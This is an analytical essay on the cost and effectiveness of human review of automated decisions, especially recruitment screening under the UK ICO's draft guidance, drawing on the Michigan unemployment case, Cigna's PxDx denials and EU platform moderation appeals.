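The errors emerged slowly. Claimants learned they had been accused when they found money missing from their pay, sometimes after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. Lawyers, including a law clinic at the University of Michigan, took on cases and repeatedly saw the same pattern. In 2015, claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated findings that year, and the state refunded about $21 million. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had seized.

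Michigan is a fair warning against automation, as supporters of human review often say, but it didn't test openly acknowledged automation. The agency didn't tell claimants clearly what the accusation was based on or that software had made it, and many didn't receive the notice in time to object. An employer that followed Article 22C would have to do almost everything that Michigan left out. The case does show that a right of appeal is of little use to people who don't know a decision has been made about them.

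### Cigna's doctors

American health insurers often need a doctor's sign-off to refuse a claim on medical grounds, so they are a good place to look for nominal review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx that compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If that pair isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors to be refused.

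Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each. One doctor refused around 60,000 in a single month. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 refusals at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it covered common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. It added that the check takes place after treatment, so it can't deny anyone care.

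The company's reply is partly persuasive. If a bill lists a test that the policy doesn't cover for that diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing in the file to weigh. In that case, an openly automatic refusal with a simple way to add a missing diagnosis would have worked just as well. But the company doesn't explain why it needed a doctor to sign each batch, and a refusal can still leave a patient with a bill for a test she has already had.

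One of those patients, himself a doctor, kept appealing Cigna's refusal to pay about $350 for his vitamin D test until an outside reviewer overturned it. According to the investigation, a Cigna document had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let central claims continue. The patients argue that software decided whether care was necessary, although their insurance plans said a medical director would. The judge considered only whether the allegations were plausible and did not decide whether they were true.

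Since January 2025, California law has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make decisions on medical necessity, and has forbidden insurers from leaving such refusals to AI alone. The law makes nominal review more clearly illegal, but no easier to detect. Cigna's patients couldn't have learned from their letters that a doctor had spent only a second on their claim. Reporters found out from internal time records and former employees.

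### Content moderation in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to the UK's arrangement for acknowledged automation. It lets a platform remove a post by software alone. Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons that says whether it used automated means to find the post or decide on it. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform cannot make by automated means alone.

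In that wording, "supervision" could mean that a trained person considers every complaint, or that the person oversees software that answers most complaints, and confirms its results in batches. The second reading would bring back nominal review where the law was meant to require a person. The phrase "not solely" suggests that the person has to do something in each case, but the Act doesn't specify how much. The ICO's draft guidance is stricter, since it applies its criteria for meaningful involvement to every review that a person requests.

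Online platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, far more than any employer or tax office makes. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that, in the first two years the Digital Services Act applied in full, users challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of those, or nearly 50 million.

Platforms restored tens of millions of posts and accounts because users objected, which shows that a right to complain can work at an enormous scale. A critic could fairly answer that the platforms shouldn't have taken them down in the first place, and that a post about today's election loses most of its value if it is only restored next week.

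A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Only a tiny, persistent fraction of users take disputes this far, but the platform had already had a chance to correct most of these decisions. Applicants in the UK have no comparable body to go to, other than the ICO or a court.

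Disclosure depends on platforms describing themselves correctly. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to a public database in its first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies in the data, most of all in X's. A company that has to label each decision as automated or human can get it wrong, by accident or on purpose, as the ICO's employers did when they called their tools decision support.

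The Act also requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, with the number of complaints, how many decisions they reversed and indicators of how often their automated tools make mistakes. A similar duty would be useful in recruitment, where no British employer has to publish how many rejected applicants asked for a review or how many of them got an interview as a result.

### What an appeal rate can and can't show

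American insurers also have to report appeals, and the figures are relevant to how much the UK safeguards would correct. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed against fewer than 1% of these refusals, and insurers overturned 44% of those appealed.

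Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, often require approval before treatment. KFF counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

| Decisions | Challenged | Changed in the person's favour | Reason for caution |
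|---|---|---|---|
| German tax assessments, all taxes | Several million a year | Roughly two-thirds | Many taxpayers send missing evidence |
| US marketplace insurance claims, 2023 | Under 1% of refusals | 44% | Few people appeal |
| Medicare Advantage approvals, 2023 | 11.7% of refusals | 81.7% | Includes partial reversals |
| Platform decisions in the EU, two years to early 2026 | About 165 million | About 30% | Covers very different kinds of decision |

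The percentages in the third column are not error rates. Of every 1,000 refused marketplace claims, fewer than 10 lead to an appeal, and about four of those appeals succeed. The insurer therefore later judged about four of its own refusals wrong. Nobody challenged the other 990 or so, and anywhere from hardly any to several hundred of them could have been wrong. The 44% is a poor guide to those refusals because people who appeal may have stronger or weaker cases than people who don't.

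The Michigan agency reviewed the cases itself instead of waiting for claimants to complain, so it could calculate a rate for all 62,784. Michigan's are the only figures from these institutions that come close to measuring how often the original decision was wrong. An employer could similarly review a random sample of its rejections.

The low marketplace figure suggests that review on request may correct few mistakes. The invented example of an employer with 500 mistaken rejections assumed that 5% of those people would ask for a review, so that 20 got a second chance. If only 1% asked, five people would get a review and four would succeed. The other 496 would stay rejected, even though the employer had complied with the law and had an excellent reviewer.

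Medicare Advantage offers a more hopeful example, with about one refusal in nine leading to an appeal. This was probably partly because patients still needed the treatment and a doctor who knew the system could help them ask for it. Rejected job applicants have no such help, but they may also be more likely to request a review while the job is still open. An employer that sends rejections early and lets applicants request a review with one click might receive more challenges than an insurer does over an old bill. No one has published figures that would settle this.

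### Why a job shortlist is different

A tax bill usually has a correct amount. Two competent officials with the same receipts should arrive at nearly the same figure, and a court can settle disagreements, so a reviewer has something to check the software against. Insurance claims are fairly similar, though doctors disagree about which treatment is necessary. Decisions about insults and satire are much harder to check this way. Two good recruiters can disagree about an application for a trainee manager's job without either making a mistake. A reviewer may find that the tool overlooked two years of relevant work, but there is no established answer to whether the applicant deserved an interview.

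The applicant also has less information than the taxpayer for spotting a mistake. Someone who earned €41,000 can see at once that an assessment based on €51,000 is wrong. An applicant who scored 31 may have given good answers, but she can't compare them with the answers of the people who got through.

Correcting one person's tax bill has no noticeable effect on other taxpayers. Insurers and platforms can likewise reverse 50 or 50 million decisions without choosing between the people who complained. But an employer with a fixed number of interview slots who reverses a rejection has to add a slot or drop another applicant. Hiring is most like tax assessment when the employer applies a minimum standard that any number of applicants can meet, such as a required licence or a pass mark on a test, because the employer can correct one person's result without changing anyone else's.

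A late correction may also help less in hiring than in tax or content moderation. A German taxpayer has a month to object and a platform user in the EU has six, and either can still get more or less what they should have had, as money or as a restored account. Even when such a remedy is available, delay can do lasting harm. Michigan's refunds came years after the state had taken people's wages, and a refund doesn't undo an eviction. In hiring, the employer may have filled the job before it answers the challenge.

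The organisations also have different aims. German tax officials must consider facts in the taxpayer's favour as well as those against her, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, so they fail at their own task when they send a wrong bill. An employer that fills its 100 places with good people has done what it set out to do, even if the software turned away 200 who were better. It has no shortfall to explain to an auditor, and nobody outside will ask it to recheck the rejections.

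## What do the two routes cost, and can they be combined?

If nobody outside asks an employer to recheck its rejections, the employer has to decide for itself how much checking is worth paying for. The ICO's draft impact assessment lists most of the costs of complying with the rules on automated decisions but gives monetary figures for very few of them, so any comparison has to start from invented figures.

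### A simple model

Genuine review takes

N × t

hours, where N is the number of applications and t is the time a recruiter spends on each. Acknowledged automation takes

F + r × R × T

hours. Here F is the fixed work of testing the tool, assessing its risks and preparing explanations, R is the number of rejections, r is the share of rejected applicants who challenge the result, and T is the time each challenge takes.

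In the ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 roles, N is 10,000 and R is 9,900. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a recruiter needs six minutes per application (t = 0.1), the fixed work takes 200 hours, a challenge takes half an hour and 1% of rejected applicants make one. Then the two routes take

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 hours

200 + 0.01 × 9,900 × 0.5 ≈ 250 hours

Both totals leave out the interviews, which the employer has to hold either way, and the price of the software. The ICO puts an hour of a manager's time at £35, including non-wage costs. At that rate, genuine review costs £35,000 and automation about £8,700, a difference of roughly £260 per hire. Most large employers could afford that if they thought it worthwhile.

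The routes cost the same when the challenge rate reaches

r = (N × t − F) / (R × T) = 800 / 4,950 ≈ 16%

The size of the recruitment round matters too, because the employer has to do the fixed work whether 500 people apply or 50,000. If nearly everyone gets a rejection, so that R is close to N, automation becomes cheaper once N exceeds

F / (t − r × T) = 200 / 0.095 ≈ 2,100 applications

An employer with fewer applications than that would save time by reading them all.

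### Replacing the guesses

The ICO's 10,000 applications are close to what a large graduate recruiter receives. Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025) reports a poll of 155 large companies that recruited over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications. The average is about 11,600 per company, though a few very popular employers probably pull it up.

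The Institute of Student Employers, which ran the poll, reports that employers received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3 and 140 in each of the next two years. Employers in retail, consumer goods and tourism received 290. At six minutes per application, the reading time for an average vacancy has grown from under four hours to 14. An employer with 140 applications per vacancy would reach the 2,100-application mark with about 15 vacancies.

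Recruiters say they spend much less than six minutes. Hiring managers in CV Genius' *What do hiring managers really want to see on your CV* reported an average of 2 minutes 17 seconds per CV. An older survey of over 860 recruiters, reported in the University of Bath's *Recruiters' most hated CV phrases revealed* (2016), gives 3 minutes 14 seconds per application. In ResumeGo's *Survey* of 418 American hiring professionals in early 2024, 81% spent less than a minute on a CV at the first screening, according to StandOut CV's *You've spent hours perfecting your CV*. Totaljobs' *What's slowing down your hiring?* (2025) found that screening CVs took 3.6 hours per vacancy. For a vacancy with ISE's 140 applications, that would be about a minute and a half each, but the two surveys cover different employers.

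Most of these figures come from companies that sell CV advice or job advertisements, and recruiters may not know how long they take. The choice of figure still makes a big difference to the model. At 2 minutes 17 seconds each, reading all 10,000 applications takes about 380 hours, and a challenge rate of under 4% is enough to make automation take more hours than human review. At one minute each, reading takes 167 hours, which is less than the fixed work of automation alone.

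Automation therefore saves a lot of time only when compared with careful reading. The reported times mostly cover glancing through a CV, but genuine review in the ICO's sense would also include considering the applicant's answers and the score, and recording what the recruiter did. In a survey by Kickresume, a CV-building company, 62% of HR professionals admitted they had rejected candidates without fully reading their CVs, according to Digital Journal. Six minutes seems a fair guess for properly reviewing a short application and may be too low for a long one.

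The model's weakest input is its 200 hours of fixed work, or five weeks of one person's time. The ICO estimates that reading its guidance once takes 3 hours 10 minutes and costs £111, and calls this a conservative lower bound because several teams in a large organisation will need to read it. It also lists impact assessments, new policies and contracts, supplier checks, fairness testing, record keeping and requests from applicants, but doesn't estimate the hours for any of them. Monthly bias reviews alone would take almost half of the 200 hours if each took a day. If the fixed work took 600 hours, automation would still be cheaper for 10,000 applications, but only with a challenge rate below about 8%.

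Both routes require some of this work, though. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* requires an impact assessment for partly automated systems as well as solely automated ones, so an employer still needs one when a recruiter reads the applications carefully. If half of the 200 hours applied to both routes, automation would start to save time at about 1,050 applications instead of 2,100. An employer avoids nearly all of the fixed work only if it reads applications without a scoring tool.

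The challenge rate is also a guess. In the insurance systems with published figures, people appealed from under 1% to about 12% of refusals. At 12%, automation would take roughly 800 hours, still less than careful reading. But applicants who use AI to write cover letters can also use it to write challenges, and if an employer makes challenging easy, as it should, far more people may do it than expected.

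Challenges also arrive all at once after the rejections go out, and the employer normally has a month to answer them. At the break-even rate of 16%, about 1,600 people would challenge their rejections, and answering them would take 800 hours, or five people working full time for that month. Genuine review costs more in the basic example but is easier to plan for.

Applicants spend far more time than the employer does on either route. A survey in HRreview's *How long is too long?* found that candidates spent an average of 42 minutes on each application, which comes to 7,000 hours for 10,000 applications. Genuine review would give each applicant six minutes of someone's attention, and a challenge would give half an hour to the few applicants who ask for one.

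### Counting corrected mistakes

Acknowledged automation, the cheaper route, may also leave more people wrongly rejected. Suppose that 5% of the 9,900 rejections, or 495, are wrong, and that a careful reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes she sees. Under genuine review, she sees every rejection and corrects about 297 mistakes. Under acknowledged automation, she sees only the rejections that people challenge. If 10% of those wrongly rejected challenge the decision, she sees about 50 mistakes and corrects about 30.

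The figure of 495 makes sense only if a wrong rejection means turning away someone who met the employer's standard. If the employer instead wants to interview the best 300 applicants, it can wrongly leave out at most 300 people, and every correction takes an interview away from someone else.

On these numbers, the extra 750 hours of genuine review correct 267 more mistakes, with each correction taking an average of 2.8 hours and costing just under £100. That is cheap if one of the 267 applicants turns out to be an excellent employee, and cheaper still from the applicants' point of view. An employer that already has plenty of good candidates may get little for its money.

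A 60% correction rate is generous, given how poorly reviewers did in the experiments when they could see a recommendation. But a recruiter who read every file would need to catch only 6% of the mistakes to match the 30 that challenges correct. The more serious problem is that she could also overturn some of the 9,405 correct rejections. If she overturned 3% of them, she would put through 282 unsuitable people along with the 297 suitable ones she would find at the 60% rate. Recruiters with the better tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment overruled correct recommendations considerably more often than that, though in a different kind of task.

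The assumption about challenges is generous too. It is that 1% of all rejected applicants challenge the result, but 10% of the wrongly rejected do. Half of the 99 challengers would then have a good case, although only one rejection in 20 was wrong, so people would have to be remarkably good at judging their own applications. If wrongly rejected applicants were no more likely to challenge than anyone else, about five of them would do so and three would succeed.

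### Can monitoring make up the difference?

An employer that automates will correct more mistakes if it uses challenges to find faults in the tool. Suppose one fault, such as ignoring voluntary work, caused a fifth of the 495 mistakes, and the employer found it from a handful of challenges. Fixing the tool and rescoring everyone before filling the interview slots would correct 99 mistakes, most of them affecting people who never filed a challenge. Challenges to the remaining 396 would correct about 24 more, for a total of 123 instead of 30.

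A corrected tool also makes fewer mistakes the following year. In the basic example, genuine review leaves 198 people wrongly rejected. To match that, acknowledged automation would need the tool's error rate to fall from 5% to about 2.1%. This may be realistic if a few faults cause most of the errors. It is less likely if the errors involve unusual careers, each misjudged for a different reason.

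Employers that choose genuine review can also improve their tools, and may have better evidence for doing so. In the example, their recruiters correct 297 mistakes, ten times as many as the challenges reveal, so any pattern should be easier to see. But the employer learns from these corrections only if the recruiters record why they overruled the score and someone reads the records.

Nominal review corrects few errors, but it takes very little staff time. A manager who confirms each rejection in two seconds gets through all 9,900 in under six hours.

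| Route | Hours | Cost at £35 an hour | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine review | 1,000 | £35,000 | 297 | 198 |
| Acknowledged automation | 250 | £8,700 | 30 | 465 |
| Acknowledged automation, with one fault found and everyone rescored | 250, plus the repair | £8,700, plus the repair | 123 | 372 |
| Nominal review, two seconds each | 6 | £200 | About 0 | 495 |

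The £200 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the safeguards, which an employer that practises nominal review still owes applicants. The employer also learns nothing that would help it improve the tool, because applicants don't challenge decisions they believe a person considered, and a manager who spends two seconds on each file won't find the faults.

Nominal review takes 165 hours if a manager spends a minute on each rejected file, looking at little more than the score. That is two-thirds of the time open automation would take, and the employer could have spent those hours testing the tool or answering challenges.

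### Automate the sift, read the shortlist

An employer can combine the two routes. In its advice to jobseekers, the ICO describes a common arrangement in which high scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while software may reject anyone below a set threshold before a recruiter sees their application. The ICO says this is legal if the safeguards are in place.

Suppose software rejects 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants and recruiters read the other 1,000 applications properly. The reading takes 100 hours, the fixed work takes 200 and handling challenges takes 45, for a total of 345 hours. The 9,000 are entitled to reasons and a review because they received a solely automated decision. The employer doesn't owe the other 1,000 these safeguards, provided a recruiter really considers each of them, including those with the lowest scores on the shortlist.

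In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO expects employers that provide meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. An employer can combine the two routes by automating the whole first sift and reviewing the whole shortlist, but it shouldn't have a person review some candidates and rely only on a score for others at the same stage.

That expectation could be a problem for a more efficient version, in which recruiters also read the applications just below the cut-off. Mistakes may well cluster there, because a small error in the score is enough to put someone on the wrong side. Suppose the software would have rejected 9,900 applications, recruiters read the 2,000 closest to the cut-off, and these 2,000 contain 60% of the mistakes. Reading them takes 200 hours, and the whole process takes about 440. The recruiters correct 178 mistakes and challenges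 lead to another 12 corrections, so the employer gets almost two-thirds of the corrections of full genuine review in less than half the time.

An employer could try to satisfy the ICO by making the borderline group a separate stage with a published score range, and by offering the safeguards to every rejected applicant, including those a recruiter has already considered. The ICO hasn't said whether this would be enough. A bigger practical problem is that the tool's mistakes may not cluster in the borderline range. Someone who ran a market stall for four years may score 12 because the tool couldn't match her experience to its criteria, and a recruiter who reads only applications scoring 30 to 39 will never see hers.

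### Let the software say only yes

In the opposite arrangement, software advances strong applicants automatically and a person considers every rejection. This is attractive because the software can do little direct harm, and it would be the easiest combination to defend in the EU, where the general prohibition still applies.

Letting software accept applicants while people review the rest saves almost no time in a competitive recruitment round. If software fills all 100 places and recruiters read the other 9,900 applications, they spend 990 hours instead of 1,000. The saving grows with the share of applicants accepted. A letting agent that accepts 90% of 10,000 applicants would need to read only 1,000 files, which would take 100 hours at the same speed. German tax offices do something similar when they automate ordinary returns and send unusual ones to officials.

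The arrangement can also become a formality without anyone noticing, unless the employer keeps some interview slots open until the recruiter has finished the other files. She would also know that the software hadn't chosen any of the applicants whose files she was reading, so she wouldn't start from a neutral position.

### Random audits

An employer that automates openly can estimate how often the tool is wrong by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. A 5% sample of 9,900 rejections is 495 applications, which take about 50 hours to read. On the assumptions used so far, about 25 of those rejections are mistakes, and a careful reader finds 15 of them.

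A sample of this size is large enough to show whether the tool is roughly as good as the vendor claimed, but not to measure small improvements. Even with perfect readers, a true error rate of 5% could by chance look like anything from about 3% to 7%. To tell whether a repair had reduced the rate from 5% to 4%, an employer would need a much larger sample or several years of data. Adding a few real mistakes that the employer already knows about would help show how many the readers miss.

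The legal position of each part of a combined process looks roughly like this under UK law and the ICO's draft guidance:

| Part of the process | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about the right to work | Fixed rule, not a decision in the ICO's view | Ordinary data protection duties, but no right to a review under Article 22C |
| Rejection because of a fit score | Solely automated significant decision | Reasons, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
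| Automatic progress to the next stage | Solely automated, and possibly significant even though the result is favourable | Safeguards are prudent if the employer is unsure |
| Rejection after a recruiter has considered the case | Human decision | No right to a review under Article 22C |
| Random audit of automated rejections | A check on the tool | The unchecked rejections remain solely automated |

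The entry on automatic progress is an inference. The ICO counts both approving and refusing someone's access to a benefit or licence as decisions with legal effect, so a favourable decision can also be significant. An invitation to interview has no such legal effect, but it does affect a person's employment opportunities, which the ICO tells organisations to consider. In practice, few people would challenge an invitation.

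### Fewer applications to decide

Both routes become less burdensome if fewer people apply. An employer with 2,000 applications could read them all in 200 hours, at six minutes each, and would have little reason to automate.

Fixed eligibility rules are the simplest way to reduce the number of applications that people must read. If three in ten of the 10,000 applicants lack a licence that the job requires, a yes/no question saves 300 hours of reading. But employers may add rules that the job doesn't need, just to reduce numbers. Many British graduate schemes used to require at least an upper second-class degree, which is easy to check but excludes many capable people. The accountancy firm PwC dropped that requirement for its UK graduate roles in 2022 to widen its pool of applicants. A strict rule can also amount to indirect discrimination, and yes/no questions give an advantage to applicants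 who lie.

Employers can instead limit how often one person applies. Google, for example, has allowed people three applications in any 30 days. This stops someone from applying for every vacancy on the site, but does little about the main source of the growth, because a student who applies once to each of 150 employers never reaches any employer's limit. ISE's *Students use AI to compete yet oppose AI assessment* found that some students had applied for between 101 and 200 roles, and that 66% of them used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those with fewer than 20 applications.

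A limit across all employers would work better, but someone would have to enforce it. UCAS, which handles applications to British universities, can restrict each applicant to five courses because nearly all applicants use it. Graduate employers have no equivalent, and might face competition-law questions if they set one up. A limit across employers would also be hardest on people who tend to be rejected unfairly, since they need more applications to find an employer that treats them fairly.

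An employer can close the advertisement early without anyone else's cooperation. Teach First, a British charity that trains teachers, recruits on a rolling basis and closes subjects as they fill up. An employer that stopped at 3,000 applications would need 300 hours to read them all, and people who arrived too late would not have spent 42 minutes on an application that nobody read. But speed is a poor measure of suitability. It favours people with free time, a careers adviser or a program that applies for them automatically over carers and disabled applicants who need longer. Announcing a short application window well in advance can reduce the problem, but the employer then can't be sure how many people will apply.

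A lottery among qualified applicants avoids rewarding speed. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 meet the job's fixed requirements, and the employer draws 1,000 of them at random and has recruiters read those properly, which takes 100 hours. If 400 of the 4,000 are outstanding, the draw will include about 100 of them, so the employer can still fill its 100 places well if its recruiters recognise good applicants.

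Other institutions have chosen people by lottery. In 2022 the British Academy began awarding its small research grants by lottery among proposals that its assessors had judged good enough. For decades, Dutch medical schools used a lottery that gave applicants with better school grades a better chance. Lotteries don't reject the same person everywhere for the same reason, whereas a widely used scoring tool might. An employer can also truthfully tell people that they lost a draw.

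A draw gives the other 3,000 qualified applicants, including 300 outstanding ones, no chance to make their case. If a fit score predicts performance even moderately well, an employer would probably hire better people by using the score than by holding a draw. Applicants may also feel insulted if they lose a draw after completing a long assessment, so the draw should come first. The employer would need to stop people from entering twice. If it has promised an interview to every disabled applicant who meets the minimum requirements, it would also need to take those applicants out of the draw.

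Data protection law probably treats a pure draw differently from a fit score, because picking at random doesn't involve evaluating applicants, although the ICO's draft doesn't mention lotteries. But if software decides who is qualified to enter, or uses a fit score to set each person's chances, as a Dutch-style weighted draw would require, the employer is profiling applicants again. It should then give those who lose the same safeguards as anyone else whom software has rejected.
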